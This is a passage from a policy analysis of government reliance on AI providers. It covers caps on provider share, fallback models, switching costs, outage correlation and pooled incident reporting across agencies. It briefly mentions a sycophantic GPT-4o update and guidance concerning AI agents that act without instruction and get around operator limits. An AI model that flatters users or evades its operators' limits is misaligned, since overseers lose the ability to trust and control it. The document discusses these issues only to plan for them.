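The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill proposed on 3 June, takes a softer approach than a cap. According to its explanatory text, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed the bill as legislation in progress on 18 November.

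Every two years, member states would have to assess the risks in public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order. They would assign each activity one of the top three of four "assurance levels", which set increasingly strict conditions on the provider, including its freedom from foreign control. If an activity had to move to another service, the state would have at most 12 months to move it. Buyers could claim an exemption if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

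The bill requires only that states "consider whether a multi-vendor or multi-cloud strategy is appropriate". An official can comply by considering the question briefly and deciding against it. The clause also covers cloud services rather than AI models as such.

The bill sets an objective that states award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized firms. Because this is a minimum for a group of companies, one large provider could still hold the remaining 75%, which would put the concentration index above 0.56. The Commission also wants to raise European providers' share of the whole market from about 15% to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Its scenarios for that year range from 10% to 17%. These probably describe what would happen without the law, so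 they show how much the law would have to raise the share to reach 30%.

European cloud companies object that the bill is too weak in some places and too strict in others. In March, their trade association, CISPE, led a group of chief executives who asked for reserved shares of public contracts, or at least a duty to buy European or explain why not (CISPE, *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA*, 2026). The bill included neither. CISPE complained that buyers don't even have to check whether a European service exists, and warned that a foreign-controlled company could sell through a European reseller that holds the contract and meets the conditions (CISPE, *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, 2026). By July, it was arguing that the bill would increase dependence on US technology because most independent European providers can't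 meet the conditions (Lauwereys, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, 2026).

CISPE's members would gain from the changes they want, and none of these objections is about the multi-vendor clause. But Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, researchers without that interest, reached a similar conclusion in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). They judge the bill more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market to a wider range of providers. The Commission's own estimates support them. It expects about 70% of public uses to need only the lowest level, which the large American cloud companies can generally meet, and another 20% to need the second, for which they could also qualify.

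The bill is mainly about who controls the provider, and a government could fully address that by using one European company for all its AI systems. That would protect against an American order, but an outage or a faulty update there would stop every system at once.

### The case against caps

Security researchers have argued about this kind of limit for more than twenty years. In September 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a paper about Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing. They argued that when nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw exposes nearly all of them, and an attack can spread faster than people can respond. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in government or in any critical industry, and that common standards should let different systems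 work together.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that was then fighting Microsoft over competition, published the paper. It now opposes the EU bill, and its *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) argues that excluding foreign firms would leave buyers with much less choice. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because capping every large supplier is a different policy from preferring domestic ones, but both have tended to suit the association's members.

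By 2010, Schneier himself saw three flaws in the original argument, which he listed in *Software Monoculture*, an essay from a debate with the security expert Marcus Ranum. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, so attacks rarely reach all of them. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by less skilled staff. Third, two or three varieties are far fewer than the thousands found in nature, and each new one gives attackers another way in.

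His first objection is weaker for hosted AI models than it was for desktop software. Thousands of customers use the same running service, and the provider can change it for all of them overnight, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-4o. Agencies can use different instructions and pin different versions of the model, but this protects them less than separate management protected a billion desktop computers.

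The second objection is the strongest, and it applies fully to AI. Every additional model needs security approval, contracts, staff who know its quirks, and tests on real cases. A government-wide cap reduces this burden because each agency can specialise in one provider and only the central offices have to deal with them all. Even so, a government would be unwise to use more providers than it can properly vet.

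Spreading government AI systems across even a few providers helps a great deal when one has an outage or withdraws its service. Whether this also helps against attackers depends on how the systems are connected. If a break-in at any provider gives access to a shared database, each new provider makes everyone less safe. If agencies keep their data separate, a break-in at one provider exposes only the agencies that use it.

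Ken Birman and Fred Schneider made a subtler defence of uniformity in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many attacks exploit bad settings, and it is easier to get the settings right on one kind of system. For attacks that exploit flaws in the code, they recommended automated diversity, which rearranges the software differently on each machine so that an attack that works on one fails on the next. Operators get some of the benefits of variety without managing different products. Agencies have no established way to do the same with a hosted AI model. Retraining a model with fresh randomness might produce versions that share fewer errors, but they would all still depend on one company's servers and legal position.

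The CrowdStrike failure is the best recent example for Geer's side, because organisations with a mixture of systems kept part of their service. But the faulty update came from a security product that many organisations had probably chosen because it was among the best. In the same way, the safest AI model could easily attract so many critical systems that its failure becomes the largest single danger.

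The price of switching is harder to estimate. The Commission puts the cost of moving systems under the EU bill at €620 million to €4 billion over three years. It estimates that a medium-sized municipality would pay €4.7 million to €6 million over five years to move about 30% of its systems. CCIA's *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (2026) promotes a study whose total is six times the Commission's. That would make the Commission's figure about €19 billion, so the study's total must include more than the cost of moving public systems. Neither estimate is a good guide to the cost of a cap on AI models, since moving a whole system to another cloud is usually a bigger job than changing the model it calls. A cap that applied only to new systems and renewed contracts would avoid much of the cost, but it would take effect more slowly.

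Guaranteed demand can also make suppliers complacent. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns that European providers sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they grow. A cap set too low would have a similar effect. With four providers and a 30% limit, the best three can supply only 90% of the systems, so the government must give the fourth at least 10%, even if its model is poor or its price is high. A 35% limit would let the best three supply every system, so the fourth would have to compete for a share.

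## Keeping a second provider or a manual process ready

A cap limits how many systems stop when a provider fails, but it doesn't restart any of them. Under a 30% cap, one provider's failure can still stop six of a government's twenty critical systems. The people who depend on those six need a fallback that can take over the work, even if the other fourteen are still running.

### What the options cost and how fast they start

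The quickest fallback is a second model running in parallel. Both models receive every claim, and the office uses the first model's answers until that model fails. This roughly doubles the fees if the models cost the same. But the office can also use the second model to check the first, and it can see every day whether the second model can do the work.

A cheaper choice is a second model that the agency has approved, connected and tested but leaves idle. Its fees can be close to zero because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported a 40% discount for federal agencies on Claude, with no minimum purchase. The larger cost is the staff time needed to repeat the tests and update the instructions whenever the main system changes.

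An agency can also run an open-weight model on its own hardware. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download and can't later switch off or alter the agency's copy. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a July letter arguing that open-weight models help users avoid lock-in. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells the chips that run these models, but the argument is still sound for outages and most withdrawals. A downloaded copy wouldn't help if the government itself banned the model, because the ban would apply to that copy too. The agency also needs specialists and hardware that may sit idle, and it will often have to accept a weaker model.

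Older software and staff working by hand don't need a model. Older software can handle sums and deadlines but usually not a claimant's letter. Caseworkers can read the letter, but slowly.

The switching times in the table are rough estimates for a fallback that staff have fully prepared.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model in parallel | Seconds to minutes | Fees for two models | May share a cloud or blind spots with the first |
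| Second model, approved but idle | Hours to a day | Staff time for repeated tests | May lack capacity when needed |
| Open-weight model on government hardware | Minutes if running, a day or more if not | Hardware and specialists | Often less capable |
| Older software | Hours | Maintenance | Covers only routine work |
| Staff working by hand | Hours | Training and spare staff | Slow |

Suppose 25 caseworkers each decide 40 claims a day with an AI system's help, or 1,000 in total. By hand, they each decide 12, or 300 in total. If 1,000 new claims arrive each day, a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 3,500. An office that can then decide 1,100 a day needs 35 working days to catch up. The manual process is still worthwhile if the office has decided beforehand which claims come first, such as those from people with no other income.

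### Preparing a fallback

Security approval should come first, because it can take the longest. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used to need 18 months or more to approve an AI system for its classified networks, but has needed less than three months since its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The figures come from industry participants who spoke to Reuters, and it is unclear whether reviewers became more efficient or checked less.

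The agency then needs instructions tuned for each model and documents in a form both can use. It should also keep its own copy of every conversation. Many organisations connect to several providers through a gateway, a program that sends requests to another model when the first one fails. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that existing gateways treat each request separately, so the new model receives the latest message without the earlier ones. If a caseworker has used twenty messages to describe a family's circumstances, the replacement may receive only the final question and answer it without that background.

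The agency should require both models to pass the same test on its own cases, and it should keep those cases and the testing software on its own systems. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its Evals testing tool for the same day. An agency that kept that Claude model as a fallback and tested it with OpenAI's tool would have had to replace both at once, even if it had never used the fallback.

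Staff have to know how to start the fallback, who may order the switch and when. A fixed time limit is better than waiting for the provider's forecast, as a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024 illustrates. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the outage from OpenAI's reports and users' complaints. Complaints began to rise at about 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. Its engineers needed 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause and ten minutes to put a fix in place, so for most of the outage OpenAI could not have known how much longer it would last. A dispatch centre might therefore switch after one minute without answers, and a benefits office after an hour.

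### When every agency switches at once

A cap on each provider's share makes fallbacks more practical because it limits the work that other providers must take over. If a provider that runs a share s of equally large systems fails, the work of the remaining providers grows by s / (1 − s). They need 43% more capacity for government work if the share is 30%, and 233% more if it is 70%.

Agencies can pay providers to reserve capacity, and doing this together is cheaper. Suppose four providers run 6, 6, 4 and 4 systems. If every agency reserved its own replacement, the government would pay for twenty systems' worth of spare capacity. If it instead reserved enough for two systems at each provider, or eight in total, the other three could take over all the systems of any one provider that failed. This works only if the agencies have prepared their systems for different fallbacks, so that the six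 from one provider don't all move to the same rival. It wouldn't be enough if two providers failed together.

Because the failed provider's commercial customers will want the same capacity, the contract has to guarantee it, rather than offer whatever is left.

Automatic retries can make the shortage worse. In *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), 100 programs were using one provider when it returned a momentary error. All 100 retried at the same fixed intervals, and each wave exceeded the provider's limit. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault had passed almost immediately. The usual remedy is for each program to wait a random time before retrying. Agencies also need an agreed order of priority, so that ambulance dispatch doesn't compete with meeting summaries for the same capacity.

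### What contracts can secure

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB's memorandum M-25-22, sets the main rules for civilian agencies in the United States. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to renewals since then. Agencies must include terms that keep a change of vendor from becoming too expensive. These can require the vendor to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, and give the agency rights to code written under the contract. Vendors must also allow time and access for independent tests, which use agency data that the vendor can't see.

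The memorandum is weaker on model changes. It encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly, and tells them only to consider requiring notice of new features. It does not require a second provider. It also excludes national security systems, which probably include targeting platforms like Maven, where switching was hardest.

GSA, the central purchasing agency, added a more specific clause for AI contracts that took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Before replacing a model, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency test the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency may run its own automated tests on the system its staff use.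 Zava, who recommends the clause as a pattern for private buyers, warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

The protection is weaker when the contractor doesn't own the model. If another company retires the model, the contractor has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. Palantir objected to an earlier draft, telling GSA that a platform company can't answer for models it doesn't control. Palantir stood to benefit from lighter duties, but it was right about the limits of its control. No clause in its contract could have kept Claude available inside Maven once the government had banned Claude.

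Contractors must also report a change that makes a model substantially less accurate or weakens its safeguards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but they have seven days from when they identify the change. OpenAI's staff noticed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a Sunday and had restored the old one by about Tuesday. Under this clause, a notice the following Sunday would still have been on time. The agency may suspend a model at any time, but it needs its own tests to know when to do so.

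When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data, including fine-tuned models and search indexes built from its documents, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential files, but an agency that hasn't copied the models and indexes it needs may have to rebuild them for the next provider. If GSA ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, which may cover little if a small order supports a widely used system.

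### How much a second provider helps

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have long had to estimate how often a backup fails along with the main equipment. A second emergency pump is of little use if the same flood or maintenance mistake disables both. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed a simple method, now called the beta-factor model, which divides each pump's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all the pumps. Beta (β) is the shared fraction.

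If each of two units is unavailable for a fraction q of the time, then:

time both are down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that separate failures happen to coincide.

Suppose an agency has two AI providers, each available 99.5% of the time, so each is down a fraction q = 0.005 of the time. One provider alone is down for 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours a year. If the two fail independently, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from outages that hit both, those shared outages last 0.1 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 hours a year. Separate outages that happen to overlap add about 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

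| Fraction of outages that hit both providers | Time both are down per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 20% | 8.9 hours |

Even with a tenth of outages shared, the second provider removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. A third would save only the 11 minutes when the first two fail at once by coincidence, because in this model shared failures stop all three. The agency would gain more from a fallback that shared failures don't affect, such as a model on its own hardware or a manual process.

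The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to switch. Chu and colleagues counted 30 outages of Claude in 14 months, or about 26 a year, though nearly all were partial. An office that took 15 minutes to switch during each one would lose 6.5 hours a year. That is more than the 4.6 hours lost when both providers are down, so switching faster can save more time than using a more independent provider.

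Nuclear engineers estimate β from years of records on similar equipment, usually identical machines in one plant. Rival AI companies run different software, which should lower β, but they may rent the same data centres, which would raise it.

### What outage records show

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their availability. In early September 2026, the figures for the previous 90 days were 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's chat service, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. That is about 467 and 778 minutes of downtime. The connections that other software uses matter more to most critical systems. For these, OpenAI reported 99.94% and Anthropic 99.5%, the same as in the worked example. OpenAI warns that these are averages and that a customer's own availability may vary.

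On 3 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had incidents that overlapped for 78 minutes. Several Claude models had problems from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, and ChatGPT had problems from 14:58 to 16:55. If the services failed independently, their published availability would imply about three minutes of overlap in 90 days. xAI's Grok also had an incident that day, while Google posted no outage notice for Gemini.

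The overlap equals 17% of ChatGPT's reported downtime and 10% of Claude's. But Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. If both incidents were partial and both companies count this way, the shares fall to 5% and 3%. One event is also too little evidence to estimate the share reliably, especially one that attracted attention because the services failed together. A tenth is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, but not a measured value.

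The cause of the overlap is also unknown. Some news coverage blamed a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for it in Microsoft's published incident history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause. Claude's problems began an hour and a half before ChatGPT's, so users switching from ChatGPT can't have started them, though they may have prolonged them.

Studies of single companies suggest where shared failures are most likely to begin. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four groups: infrastructure, model settings, the software that runs the model, and operational failures. An infrastructure failure can affect rivals that rent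 from the same cloud company, while a wrong model setting usually affects only the company that chose it. Neither study measured how often rivals fail together, but because infrastructure plays a large role, there is reason not to assume that β is close to zero.

Two providers that share no equipment can also fail together if their outages tend to occur at the same times. Chu and colleagues, whose data end in August 2024, found strong weekly patterns in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures. In the extreme case where all outages fell within the same 50 working hours each week, two otherwise independent providers would be down together for about 44 minutes a year instead of 13, always while offices were open.

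Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 is the clearest recent example of a shared cloud failure. Amazon traced it to a fault in the automated system that manages network addresses for one of its databases. For about 15 hours, the fault disrupted services that relied on the company's data centres in Northern Virginia, and people in Britain had trouble using the website of the tax authority, HMRC. The outage shows that a public body can depend on data centres in another country, and two AI models hosted in those data centres would have been equally exposed. Because this was a general cloud failure, it can't show how often AI providers fail together.

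### How fallbacks fail

The most common mistake is probably to assume that an untested fallback works. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, that appeared only when a provider failed. The gateway counted requests in progress but did not reduce the count after certain errors, so it eventually refused new requests as if it were at its limit. Only a switch-off drill, in which staff deliberately cut the connection, would have revealed the bug beforehand.

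A fallback may also share a cloud, a login service or a network connection with the system it is meant to replace. The gateway is shared too, so both models become unreachable if it stops. For every critical system, staff should be able to reach the fallback without the gateway, even if only through a separate chat window. They should also keep the instructions and phone numbers outside the system that might fail.

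Manual skill disappears more gradually. If a quarter of the caseworkers leave each year, only 42% of those who once decided claims by hand remain after three years, and they are out of practice. An office can slow this loss by deciding 2% of its claims manually. In the earlier example that is 20 claims a day, or four a week for each caseworker, and the agency can also use those decisions as new cases for testing the models. Manual practice doesn't make up for a shortage of staff, so an agency that cut jobs because the AI system did the work may have to ration the service during an outage.

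A fallback that gives worse answers is the hardest failure to notice, because the office appears to have recovered. Suppose the fallback errs on 5% of claims instead of 3%, as in the earlier example. An office that decides 1,000 claims a day would then make about 500 more wrong decisions over five weeks, which is how long civilian agencies were without Claude in 2026. A daily check of 40 random decisions would find about two errors instead of one, too small a difference to stand out in the first week. The office should therefore mark all decisions made using the fallback so that it can recheck them later.

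## Agreeing how agencies respond to a shared AI incident

An agency can start a fallback only once it knows its model has gone wrong. After a faulty change to the model, staff may see only a few odd cases, which they can explain in other ways. For example, a caseworker who finds a wrong date in a summary may blame a bad scan. Even if five other agencies are finding the same mistake, none has a reason to ask the others.

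Agencies may also need to act before they know the cause of a failure. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan, written before the system goes live, for what to do with it until the cause is known. Agencies that share a model need a joint plan of this kind.

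### What the agencies have to agree

1. **Reporting fields.** Every agency records the same facts: the system, the provider, the model version, when the error appeared, what kind of error it was, how many outputs staff checked and how many were wrong. Without the number checked, nobody can tell whether five errors are many or few.
2. **A body that compares reports.** The office that keeps the map of dependencies is the natural choice, because it knows which systems share a model. It needs reports within hours, including reports of no errors.
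3. **Thresholds.** The agencies decide in advance what counts as a shared incident, such as two critical systems losing the same model, or a set number of similar errors in half a day.
4. **A named lead.** One official, with a deputy, can declare an incident without calling a meeting.
5. **A contact at each provider.** This should be somebody who can find out what changed that morning and get the old version restored, which an account manager usually can't.
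6. **Authority to suspend a model.** GSA's contract clause lets a US agency suspend a model for itself. Somebody also needs the power to do so across the government.
7. **An order for restoring services.** Ambulance dispatch comes back before pensions, and pensions before office drafting tools. Each system has to pass its own test cases first.
8. **A review of past decisions.** Agencies recheck what they decided while the model was faulty, starting with refusals, and tell the people affected.

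Thresholds also determine what reaches senior officials. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave its staff guidance on what those officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

### Six agencies and one silent update

Suppose six benefits agencies use the same model, each through its own contractor, to summarise claims for caseworkers. Each agency handles 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day. Every hour, its staff pick five summaries at random and compare them with the original files. Normally 2% of summaries contain a serious error. At 09:00 on a Monday the provider changes the model without notice. The new version often leaves out time a claimant spent abroad, which affects eligibility, and the error rate rises to 8%.

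An agency working alone checks 40 summaries a day. It used to find about one error a day and now finds about three. An alarm set at three errors would go off by chance about 11 times a year, so the agency sets it at five. This gives it a 21% chance of noticing the fault on any given day, so noticing it takes nearly five working days on average. By Friday evening, about two of the six agencies still won't have noticed.

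Together, the six agencies check 120 summaries in half a day. They normally find two or three errors, but now they find nine or ten. If the central office sets its alarm at eight errors, it has a 75% chance of detecting the fault by 13:00 and a 94% chance by the end of Monday. This threshold would cause one or two false alarms a year, about as many as the six separate alarms combined.

A typical Monday might go like this:

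| Time | Errors found by all six | With pooled reports | Without pooled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | – | The provider changes the model | The same |
| 10:00 | 2 in 30 checks | No alarm | Two agencies have found one error each |
| 11:00 | 5 in 60 | The central office sees that four of the errors concern time abroad | Staff blame bad scans |
| 12:40 | 8 in 110 | The alarm goes off; agencies that use another model report no rise | No agency has found more than two errors |
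| 13:00 | – | The lead declares an incident and calls the provider; agencies hold all refusals and check time abroad in the original files | Work continues |
| 14:00 | – | Two agencies switch to their fallbacks | Work continues |
| 16:00 | – | The fallbacks are working, so the other four agencies switch | Work continues |
| 17:00 | – | Staff begin the review, refusals first | One agency reaches five errors and tells only its contractor |
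| Tuesday | – | The provider restores the old version; agencies test it and return in the agreed order | Five agencies are still using the faulty model |

If the six agencies pool their reports, they have to review 4,750 summaries, of which about 380 are wrong. If they don't, they produce roughly 28,000 summaries before each has noticed the fault on its own, and about 2,250 of those are wrong.

If errors had also risen at the agencies that use another model, the cause would more likely be something all the agencies share, such as a new claim form.

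The agencies could get much of this benefit without a central office. There is a 76% chance that at least one of the six raises its own alarm on Monday, and a message from that agency to the other five would prevent most of the harm. Pooling matters more when the fault is subtler. If the error rate rose only to 5%, the average agency would take about a month to notice and the first of the six about four days, while the pooled alarm would take about two days.

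These figures assume that the agencies agree on what counts as a serious error and that checkers read the original file. Someone who reads only the summary can't see what the model left out.

### When the suspension causes the stop

The power to suspend a model everywhere can itself cause a shared failure, because one wrong or hasty order can disrupt every agency that uses the model. Suppose each of the six agencies, like the one in the earlier example, can decide 1,000 claims a day with the model but only 300 by hand. If the lead suspends the model in all six and they have only the manual process, 4,200 claims a day go undecided. The faulty update adds 360 wrong summaries a day, so the order would delay nearly 12 claims for every wrong summary it prevents.

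That might still be right if the errors lead to wrongful refusals and the delay lasts only a day or two. But the lead needs both numbers before giving the order, and should first consider a smaller step, such as holding only the refusals. If a fifth of claims are normally refused, this delays 1,200 claims a day instead of 4,200. It keeps the worst errors from reaching claimants, though wrong approvals still go out.

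Working fallbacks reduce the harm of a suspension, and switching in groups limits the damage if a fallback fails. In the timeline, two agencies switch first. If the replacement model is overloaded or performs worse, the other four can still use the faulty model with extra checks. Waiting two hours leads to about 60 more wrong summaries at those four agencies.

If an attacker controls the model or it is leaking confidential files, the lead should skip staging and cut it off everywhere at once. An ambulance service might be worse off losing its dispatch tool than using one with a known flaw. The head of such a service should be able to postpone the order for a few hours, giving written reasons.

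Each order should probably also cover only one model version and one kind of use, and expire after a day unless the lead renews it. The February 2026 order had no such limits and covered every Anthropic product.

### What the United States has in place

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after testing a draft in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In the playbook, CISA asks companies and agencies to share how they detected an incident, which AI systems it affects, what the attackers did and what has worked against them. CISA can then warn others. The playbook is the closest American equivalent to the pooled reports in the example, but it is about security and sharing is voluntary.

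The playbook counts something as an incident only if it jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". A provider that updates its own model has that authority, so the playbook probably wouldn't cover the six agencies' problem.

In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the government to make AI part of incident response. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned work on standards and response frameworks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and encouraged CISA to update its playbooks. CyberScoop reported that CISA was also to involve agencies' chief AI officers.

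Ten months later, at a workshop on 14 May 2026, NIST was still defining the problem. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second includes hallucinations, sycophancy and operational failures in high-stakes settings, so wrong benefit summaries would fit. But NIST planned to focus its recommendations on harm to national security and public safety, so they may leave benefits out. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents would justify changing NIST's main guide to incident response.

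NIST, NSA and CISA published more concrete advice in October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The ten voluntary practices include severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, and concern agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take and get around the limits their operators set. A model that does its assigned task badly, for example by leaving a date out of a summary, is a different problem.

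The White House also changed course. In July, *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reported that its approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan. At the end of September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

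The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December, its leaders and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

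These commitments could make a faulty update less likely. For example, an auditor might have asked OpenAI in 2025 why it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. But the four layers concern what happens inside the companies, not who compares reports from benefits agencies or who may suspend a model across the government.

It also isn't clear who would lead. CISA has the most relevant experience, but the White House has left it out of public discussion of the task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA has also experienced the problems of planning late, because it had to write a response plan in the middle of its own security incident, according to *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026), a repost of a news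 report.

CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, has the technical staff, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Independence matters for any body that can suspend a model. After the government banned Anthropic over a contract dispute, a company would have reason to wonder whether the next suspension was technical or political. Publishing the thresholds for suspension would help, because outsiders could check whether the evidence met them.

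The Department of Homeland Security plans to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, according to ExecutiveGov. The center could compare agencies' reports if it accepted reports of ordinary malfunctions as well as attacks.

### Reporting duties in the EU and China

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The act defines the provider as whoever puts the system on the market, so for a benefits office this may be the contractor rather than the company that trained the model. An agency that finds a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

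The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than CISA's because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Systems that decide eligibility for public benefits count as high-risk, but a tool that only prepares summaries for a caseworker might not. The EU has moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Separately, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

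The deadlines suit investigation better than emergency response. A report 15 days after the Monday in the example would arrive long after most of the six agencies had found the fault themselves. A national authority could still notice that several contractors had reported the same model and tell the others.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set a much shorter deadline. Central government bodies have two hours to report a serious incident to their own cybersecurity office. Software defects count as well as attacks, so a faulty update could qualify. But the duty to report depends on severity, and an error spread thinly across six agencies might not look severe enough in any one of them.

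Companies have reason to dislike short deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of leading AI developers, advises governments to leave enough time for thorough analysis. Agencies can meet this concern by asking for a few facts within hours and the cause later. The EU also accepts an incomplete first report. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that governments shouldn't assume a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond, a warning that is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

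International cooperation has so far concentrated on the stages before an incident. In May 2026, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). An agreement on what to do when a shared model fails would be a further step.

### Committing to a response in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) proposes that governments, AI companies, cloud providers and infrastructure operators tell one another in advance how they would respond to a crisis. Mengesha observes that company safety policies concentrate on prevention. Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and these organisations may then have their most important conversations for the first time under pressure.

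Each organisation has too little reason to prepare, because it pays for the preparation while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people could pay together to avoid a climate catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. Mengesha argues that AI companies and governments face the same problem while they disagree about dangerous thresholds and can't see each other's plans.

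The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Each organisation would file a dated plan in a standard form, stating the event that would trigger action, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. In the six-agency example, it might discover a conflict that no agency could have seen from its own plan, with all six planning to switch to the same rival provider, which had reserved capacity for only two.

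Good plans could earn a company access to government contracts or lighter regulation. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond is one of the weaker parts of the design, because it would give the company reason to set its triggers so high that they were rarely met, or to shut down a model too quickly once one was. If public services depended on that model, the bond would have encouraged the kind of shutdown that the registry was meant to manage.

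Mengesha acknowledges other problems. The scenarios may be too narrow, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations may file plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out, and may treat filing as sufficient preparation. Companies could influence the panel to ignore inconvenient threats, and officials could use it to expand their own powers. Many companies would also rather keep their intentions vague to preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

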